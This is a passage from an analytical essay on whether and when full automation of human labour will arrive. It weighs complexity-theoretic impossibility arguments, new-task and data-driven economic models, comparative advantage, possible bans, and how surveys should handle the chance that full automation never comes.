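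Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where B is the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ contains those that a human might show in situation s. The first term on the right is the score from guessing at random. If two of eight possible behaviours are human, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and Ingenia's program needs to do only slightly better. She doesn't even have to find such a program every time. Her chance of success, like the margin ε(n), can be small as long as it doesn't shrink too fast when situations get more complex.

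Van Rooij and colleagues show that an efficient method for this task would also solve a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input to Hirahara's problem is strings of digits, each labeled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, efficient program can predict every label, or no short program can predict them noticeably better than chance. Solving the problem means determining which is true.

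Suppose Ingenia had an efficient method. We could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the program it produced on fresh examples, repeat this several times, and keep the best program. If that program clearly beat chance, we would conclude that the labels were predictable, and otherwise that they weren't. This would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently. Under standard assumptions about which computing problems are hard, that is impossible, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

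Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately and is wrong in exponentially many situations. They also reject building human intelligence piece by piece, because an efficient way to make and combine the pieces would be an efficient way to build the whole.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the proof and this conclusion. Ingenia's method has to learn human behaviour, but the labels in the proof may have nothing to do with people. The proof requires only that a computer can efficiently generate examples from D. Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. For example, people's chess moves almost always follow the rules. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on Hirahara's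 strings.

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues therefore shows that no efficient method can learn *every* distribution of this general kind. Computer scientists had known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would rule out training a computer to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although researchers did this in 2012. It would even apply to sorting images into bright and dark ones, which takes a few lines of code.

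Ingenia's idealized conditions don't establish that real engineers have a job at least as hard as hers. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that her job is easier because her data are perfect, but they also require her method to work on any distribution, which makes her job much harder than that of real engineers.

Guerzhoy doesn't think the proof is easy to repair. Someone would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically, then show that it is hard to learn even for methods well suited to it, as certain neural networks are to photographs. Another route would be to find some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For instance, people can encrypt messages by hand, and nobody can learn to predict the result without the secret key. But encrypting messages is hardly a natural test of intelligence, and an employer who needed it done could use software.

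Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. He adds that he hasn't proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and that it could still be intractable for some other reason.

In his 2026 paper, he also uses the argument from human workers against claims of this kind. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them were intractable, then either hard problems are easier than most computer scientists believe or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. I wouldn't put too much weight on this argument, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and its success doesn't show that a company could do the same in a few decades. Intractability also describes how fast the computation needed grows with the size of a problem, and we can't infer that rate from a single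 success.

Practical experience since 2024 fits Guerzhoy's reading better. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that AI's performance "cannot scale up", but the software tasks that models can complete have since grown from under an hour long to more than a day. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, AI and other advances already bring most of the practical benefits people would expect from fast general solutions to hard search problems. Nobody has found such solutions, but many of the cases people care about are easier than the worst ones.

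### Does a machine need to understand its work?

Even a repaired version of the proof would concern human-like behaviour, which isn't the same as useful output. A chess program can win with moves no person would consider, yet score badly for human likeness. Van Rooij and colleagues mainly worry that psychologists will mistake AI systems for models of the mind. Even if they are right about that, the same systems could still do a company's accounts.

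In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for answering Chinese messages, and whose answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program wouldn't either. Whether or not he was right, the example assumes the answers are that good, so it can't show that a machine would fail at translation.

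Dreyfus made a different kind of claim, that machines without our way of understanding would perform badly. We can test this, as we can test predictions that machines will fail at conversation or tacit skills. These predictions have mostly been wrong about written language and mathematics, but they have held up better for physical work in unfamiliar places.

In a few jobs, output can't be separated from understanding because the customer wants a mind as part of the service. Someone who pays for a sympathetic listener may feel cheated by a machine that says the right words but feels nothing. The survey questions on full automation exclude work in which being human is an advantage, so a forecaster who counts such work should give a later date, or none.

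Evidence of a limit in principle would be a task on which machines stop improving over several generations despite plentiful data and computing, while people with no special advantage keep doing it well. Robots are bad at loading a dishwasher, but they have had little data to learn from. Until they have much more, we can't tell from their failures whether the task is impossible for them or just hard.

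## Could full automation be possible and still never arrive?

Even if machines could in principle do every kind of work, full automation might never arrive, because new kinds of work could keep appearing, people could remain cheaper for some jobs, customers could insist on a human worker, or governments could halt the research. Only some of these would stop machines from becoming able to do all the work. The others would keep people employed after machines had become able to do it, and are easily mistaken for reasons to doubt feasibility.

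### Work that doesn't exist yet

In the 1900 US census, Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave his occupation as "Merchant, bicycle". Ten years later both put "Inventor, aeroplane", and by 1950 the Census Bureau had added airplane designers to its index of job titles. If someone in 1900 had listed every task in the economy and correctly predicted when machines would do the last of them, the list would have left out aviation.

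The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled this possibility in 2018. In their model, tasks are numbered from oldest to newest. Machines do every task up to number I, and people do the rest, up to the newest, N. Each new task makes the oldest one obsolete, so the total stays the same and N − I measures people's share. Automation shrinks that share by raising I, and new tasks enlarge it by raising N. If I and N rise at the same rate, machines eventually take over every task that exists today, yet people never run out of work. The two could stay in step in their model because, when automation gets ahead, labour becomes cheaper relative to machines, so firms gain less from automating further and more from finding new uses for people.

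New work has been important in the past. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The estimate is approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers held them. When they checked this against the job titles people wrote down in 1940, occupations with more new titles had more workers holding them, but the increase was smaller than the assumption implies. New titles are also often narrower versions of old work. For example, the 2018 index added "Solar photovoltaic electrician". A machine that could already do everything an electrician does might learn the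 solar version quickly.

Assuming the 60% figure is accurate, we can estimate how much work would be left for people if machines always took some time to learn new tasks. Suppose a constant proportion g of employment moves into new work each year. The share of employment in work less than L years old is then 1 − e^(−gL), and a share of 60% after 78 years implies that g is about 1.2% a year. Suppose also that machines need L years to learn each new task but can do all older work.

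| Time machines need to learn a new task | Share of work left to people |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 21% |
| 5 years | 6% |
| 1 year | 1.2% |
| 1 month | 0.1% |

In every row, strict full automation never arrives, because machines always have some work left to learn. With a lag of a year or less, hardly anyone would care. A forecaster who requires machines to do *every* task should therefore assign a higher probability to "never" than one who requires only 99%. The shares would be larger if capable machines opened up new industries faster than people did in the 20th century.

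Automation doesn't create new work by itself, either. Autor and colleagues matched the text of American patents to descriptions of jobs. Inventions that improved what an occupation produces, such as a method for strengthening fingernails, predicted where new job titles would appear, but inventions that replaced what workers do, such as a machine for processing mail, did not. The results also suggest that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than before, while the effect of inventions that create demand has not risen to match. Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion on this.

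### Could machines take the new tasks too?

Job titles are biased evidence on this question because they cover only the new work that went to people. A new task that a machine does from the beginning never becomes anyone's job. Autor and colleagues think it plausible that such tasks exist but had no way to measure them.

Mazeika and colleagues, who tested AI agents on freelance projects, argue that AI could break the historical pattern. The electronic calculator replaced people who did calculations for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they retrained for, whereas an AI system with general cognitive skills could. Their argument is convincing for a system that has such skills, but they concede that even a perfect score on their test wouldn't rule out weaknesses in work it doesn't cover.

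Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) argue in *Data-Driven Automation* that the answer depends on data. People can learn a task from few examples, while AI systems need many, so people may start with an advantage at anything new. But as people do the work, they produce the examples that machines learn from. Machines may also be able to do a new task almost immediately if it is similar enough to old ones. People will keep a changing set of jobs, made up of the newest tasks, if such tasks appear quickly and machines can apply little of what they learned on one task to another. If new tasks appear slowly and this transfer is strong, machines will take them over soon after they appear.

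The evidence on transfer between tasks is mixed. Farboodi and colleagues cite experiments in which training a language model on one task reliably improved its performance on similar tasks, but less reliably on different kinds of tasks. They also quote Demis Hassabis, who said that making large models better at coding can improve their general reasoning, but that he would like much more evidence.

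### When does learning from data reach every task?

Farboodi and colleagues also asked whether automation would become complete if the list of tasks never changed. In their model, a machine's productivity at task i is

fᵢDᵢ^η,

where Dᵢ is the amount of data about the task, fᵢ is how well machines can use it, and η, which lies between 0 and 1, is lower when extra data brings faster diminishing returns. Every unit of output adds to the data, whether a person or a machine produced it, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The result depends on η and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

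| Assumptions | Automation in the long run |
|---|---|
| Data helps only with its own task, and σ is at most 1/η | Complete in the limit |
| Data helps only with its own task, σ is above 1/η, and tasks differ enough in how well machines use data | Partial |
| Data from every task helps with every other, directly or through a chain of tasks | Complete in the limit for any σ and η |

Suppose people are as willing to buy a new factory-made house as to have an old one rewired, so σ is high. Firms then use their machines to build houses, which produces more data about building and makes the machines better at it. Rewiring never produces enough data for machines to compete with electricians. If people need both kinds of work, though, electricians keep rewiring old houses until their work has produced enough data for machines to do it more cheaply.

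Farboodi and colleagues set η to 0.2 in their simulations, so σ would have to be above 1/η, or 5, to prevent full automation. The growth models described earlier treat tasks as complements, with σ below 1. Since 1/η is always above 1, automation under that assumption is always complete in the limit.

"In the limit" means there is no year in which machines take over the last task. If the number of machines is fixed, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is the time elapsed. When η is 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so t has to grow 16-fold to halve people's share and 10,000-fold to cut it from 5% to 0.5%.

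Most of this delay comes from holding the number of machines constant. When Farboodi and colleagues let households invest in more machines, and assumed that all tasks were alike, automation became complete by a finite date. But output also became infinite by that date, which can't happen in a real economy. The result is therefore poor evidence that a final date exists, though it is decent evidence that investment greatly affects how fast automation proceeds.

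Uneven transfer of learning between tasks can also delay full automation. If data from software work mostly improves machines' performance on software, they become more valuable there, and using them elsewhere means giving up more software output. Faster learning in software can therefore postpone automation in the rest of the economy.

People keep the remaining tasks in this model because they are cheaper, even though machines could do the work.

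### When machines are better at everything

A person can stay employed in a job that a machine does better, as long as the machine has something more valuable to do. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can prepare 100 sets of accounts in an hour or make two electrical repairs, while a person can prepare one set of accounts or make one repair. If we move the machine from accounts to repairs for an hour, it makes two repairs and frees two electricians, who can prepare two sets of accounts. The economy gets the same number of repairs and 98 fewer sets of accounts, so it does better to keep the electricians doing repairs.

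Prices would lead firms to the same arrangement. If a set of accounts sells for $1, an hour of the machine's time is worth $100, so using it for a half-hour repair costs $50. An electrician who earns $30 an hour would take twice as long but cost only $30. The last column of the table shows the case where manufacturers build so many machines that an hour of machine time costs only $20.

| Job | Person at $30 an hour | Machine at $100 an hour | Machine at $20 an hour |
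|---|---|---|---|
| One set of accounts | $30 | $1 | $0.20 |
| One repair | $30 | $50 | $10 |

At $20, electricians could still find work, but only for $10 an hour or less. Comparative advantage means people can still do something useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. It also depends on people and machines being able to work separately, so it fails where a person only gets in the way.

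Langlois uses the same principle to explain how Simon could expect machines to master every human function and still expect people to have jobs. In one of Simon's examples, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, so firms should employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. The numbers were only illustrative, but American firms still employ more than a million bookkeeping clerks and hardly any stenographers. An advantage in one task can disappear when machines become plentiful or when people find another way to get the work done, as managers did when they started typing their own letters.

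Langlois argues that firms will keep building narrowly specialized machines for economic reasons, however capable AI becomes. General-purpose language models have weakened this argument, because one company can spread the cost of a single model over millions of users with different jobs.

None of this delays technical feasibility. The machine in the example can do both jobs from the start, and the electricians keep theirs only because of how firms choose to use it. But high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) also require machines to work "more cheaply" than people, which makes comparative advantage relevant again. At $100 an hour, the machine fails that test for repairs. Suppose $15 of that covers building and running the machine, and the other $85 reflects a shortage of machines. At production cost, a repair costs $7.50 and the machine passes easily. The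 survey questions don't specify which cost to use.

The gap between the two costs should close as manufacturers build more machines, unless they run short of something like chips or electricity. In Restrepo's model, the gap may stay open for inessential work, which he suggests could include "much of today's work" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anyone still doing that work would be working in a much richer economy, but labour's share of national income falls towards zero in the model as computing expands.

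### Work that people want a person to do

Computers have beaten the best human chess players for about two decades, but spectators still follow human tournaments. A machine can't replace the players because the audience wants to see people compete. If we count such work as production, full automation is impossible by definition and forecasting it is pointless. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL avoid this problem by excluding cases like jury service, so respondents who follow the instructions shouldn't give later dates because of chess players.

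Most cases are less clear. A patient might want a person to explain a diagnosis but not care whether a person analysed the blood sample, so only part of the job falls under the exclusion. Preferences and laws can also change. A country could allow machines to serve on juries, and people who now insist on a human nurse might accept a robot if their friends recommended one.

Some of the new job titles that Autor and colleagues found, such as hypnotherapist (1980), sommelier (2010) and drama therapist (2018), seem to reflect changing tastes and rising incomes more than new technology. If machines made most goods very cheap, people might spend much more of their income on services like these. Employment could then remain high long after machines could do everything else. Restrepo's conclusion about labour's share of income might not hold in that economy, because he assumes that computing can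 do all valuable work.

We can't tell from the number of sommeliers how strongly customers prefer a human, though. Restaurants have never had a machine that could do the whole job, so customers haven't had to choose between the two.

### Inevitable, or a choice?

Societies could also decide not to build the machines. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that this isn't a real option. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. They expect systems that fully replace workers to be far more useful than tools that only assist workers, so somebody will inevitably build such systems. In their view, a company can choose only whether to speed up full automation or wait for someone else to achieve it.

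In *Technocalvinism*, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago rejects this as technological determinism. He argues that people can deliberately advance some technologies ahead of others, an approach called differential technology development.

Many people will want full automation because it would be useful, but people have held back from technologies that some of them wanted. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but many countries ban cloning a child, and three decades later nobody has credibly reported doing it. This is a weak precedent because few people want a cloned child and there is little money in it, whereas full automation would give an enormous advantage to any company or army that had it. Nuclear power is a closer precedent in this respect. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but China kept building them, so one country's decision didn't stop the technology.

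To prevent full automation forever, a restriction would have to hold everywhere and never lapse. If it has a 10% chance of failing in each decade, its chance of lasting a century is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and its chance of lasting two centuries is 12%. Even a fairly durable ban would therefore probably only delay full automation. A ban with a 1% chance of failing in each decade would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, but it would have to be far more stable than most treaties.

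Drago could be right that people can choose the order in which technologies arrive, and Barnett and colleagues could still be right that full automation comes eventually. Anyone defending a high probability that it never arrives has to explain why restraint would last. Barnett and colleagues need to rule out not only a lack of demand but also a catastrophe that ends industrial civilization, which would stop automation however useful it was.

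The effect of a restriction also depends on what it covers. If a government bans robots from working as electricians, the date of technical feasibility doesn't change, since somebody could still build them. But a ban on research could keep the necessary methods from ever becoming known.

### How to include "never" in a forecast

Let T be the date on which full automation arrives. The probability that it arrives by year t is

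P(T ≤ t) = pF(t),

where p is the probability that it ever arrives, and F(t) is the probability that it arrives by year t if it arrives at all. The probability of never is 1 − p. As t increases, F(t) approaches 1 and the overall probability levels off at p. The forecast therefore has a 50% date only if p is more than one half, and that date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5/p.

The milestone determines which scenarios count towards 1 − p. For technical feasibility, they include research ending permanently and machines never catching up with new tasks. Comparative advantage and bans on using machines count only if the forecast is about adoption, or if "more cheaply" refers to market prices.

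The Forecasting Research Institute came close to asking about p and F separately in its question on non-physical AGI. Its LEAP experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, conditional on that, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall 50% date was about 2057. The table keeps the conditional dates, with linear interpolation between them, but changes the 80%.

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Overall 50% date |
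|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 |
| 90% | 2053 |
| 80% | 2057 |
| 70% | 2063 |
| 60% | 2077 |
| Below 50% | None before 2100 |

Lowering the probability that AGI ever arrives from 100% to 80% delays the 50% date by only seven years, but lowering it from 70% to 60% delays it by 14. Two forecasters could agree about when AGI would arrive if it did, but one could give 2050 as the 50% date while the other had no such date this century.

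The calculation combines medians from separate answers and counts AGI that hasn't arrived by 2100 as never arriving. But the experts' remaining 20% includes AGI that arrives later, as well as AGI that exists but that most of the panel doesn't recognize, so the median expert's probability that AGI never arrives is probably below 20%. How we divide that 20% doesn't affect the 2057 date, but it would determine whether the probability ever reaches 90%. A forecast of full automation, which includes physical work, would need a lower p, a later F, or both.

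The same figures imply how a forecaster should react if AGI fails to appear. By year t, the probability that it won't come before 2100 should have risen to

(1 − p) / (1 − pF(t)).

With p at 0.8, this probability is 33% if 2050 passes without AGI and 50% if 2065 does. In practice, forecasters would also have decades of other evidence by then.

### Two clusters of researchers

AI Impacts doesn't ask in its surveys whether full automation will ever be feasible, and the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers always approach 100%. Some respondents who gave very distant dates may therefore doubt that it will happen at all. In the 2023 survey, at least 15% of those asked to name the year by which FAOL would have a 90% chance of happening put it 500 or more years away.

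When Adamczewski looked at the probabilities these individual curves gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one big cluster near 0 and another near 1. The cluster near 0 can include people who expect full automation eventually, because a researcher who confidently expects it in 2200 also gives almost no chance for 2100. The people in the data who come closest to expecting that it will never happen are the minority whose curves still showed doubt about 2500.

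Answers about HLMI didn't split like this for any year, which is a good reason to doubt that the clusters represent two schools of thought about what machines can do. Both groups were random, so they should contain about the same proportion of people who think machines will never be able to do some work, and those people should give HLMI a low probability too. Misreadings of the FAOL question are a more likely cause. Some respondents forecast adoption, and others may have thought of jobs that customers will always want a person to do. The two answer formats may have contributed to the split, but they can't fully explain it because the HLMI group had them too.

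The clusters also make the pooled date harder to interpret. If half of the researchers gave a 5% chance by 2100 and the other half gave 95%, the average would be 50%, although nobody thought the odds were even. On the original FAOL curve, which reaches 80% only in 2843, a fifth of the pooled probability lies more than 800 years away. That is effectively a 20% chance of never, but it comes from averaging and curve-fitting, and no respondent had a chance to state it. A better survey would ask whether full automation will ever be feasible, then ask for dates assuming it will, and specify whether jobs such as juror and chess champion count.
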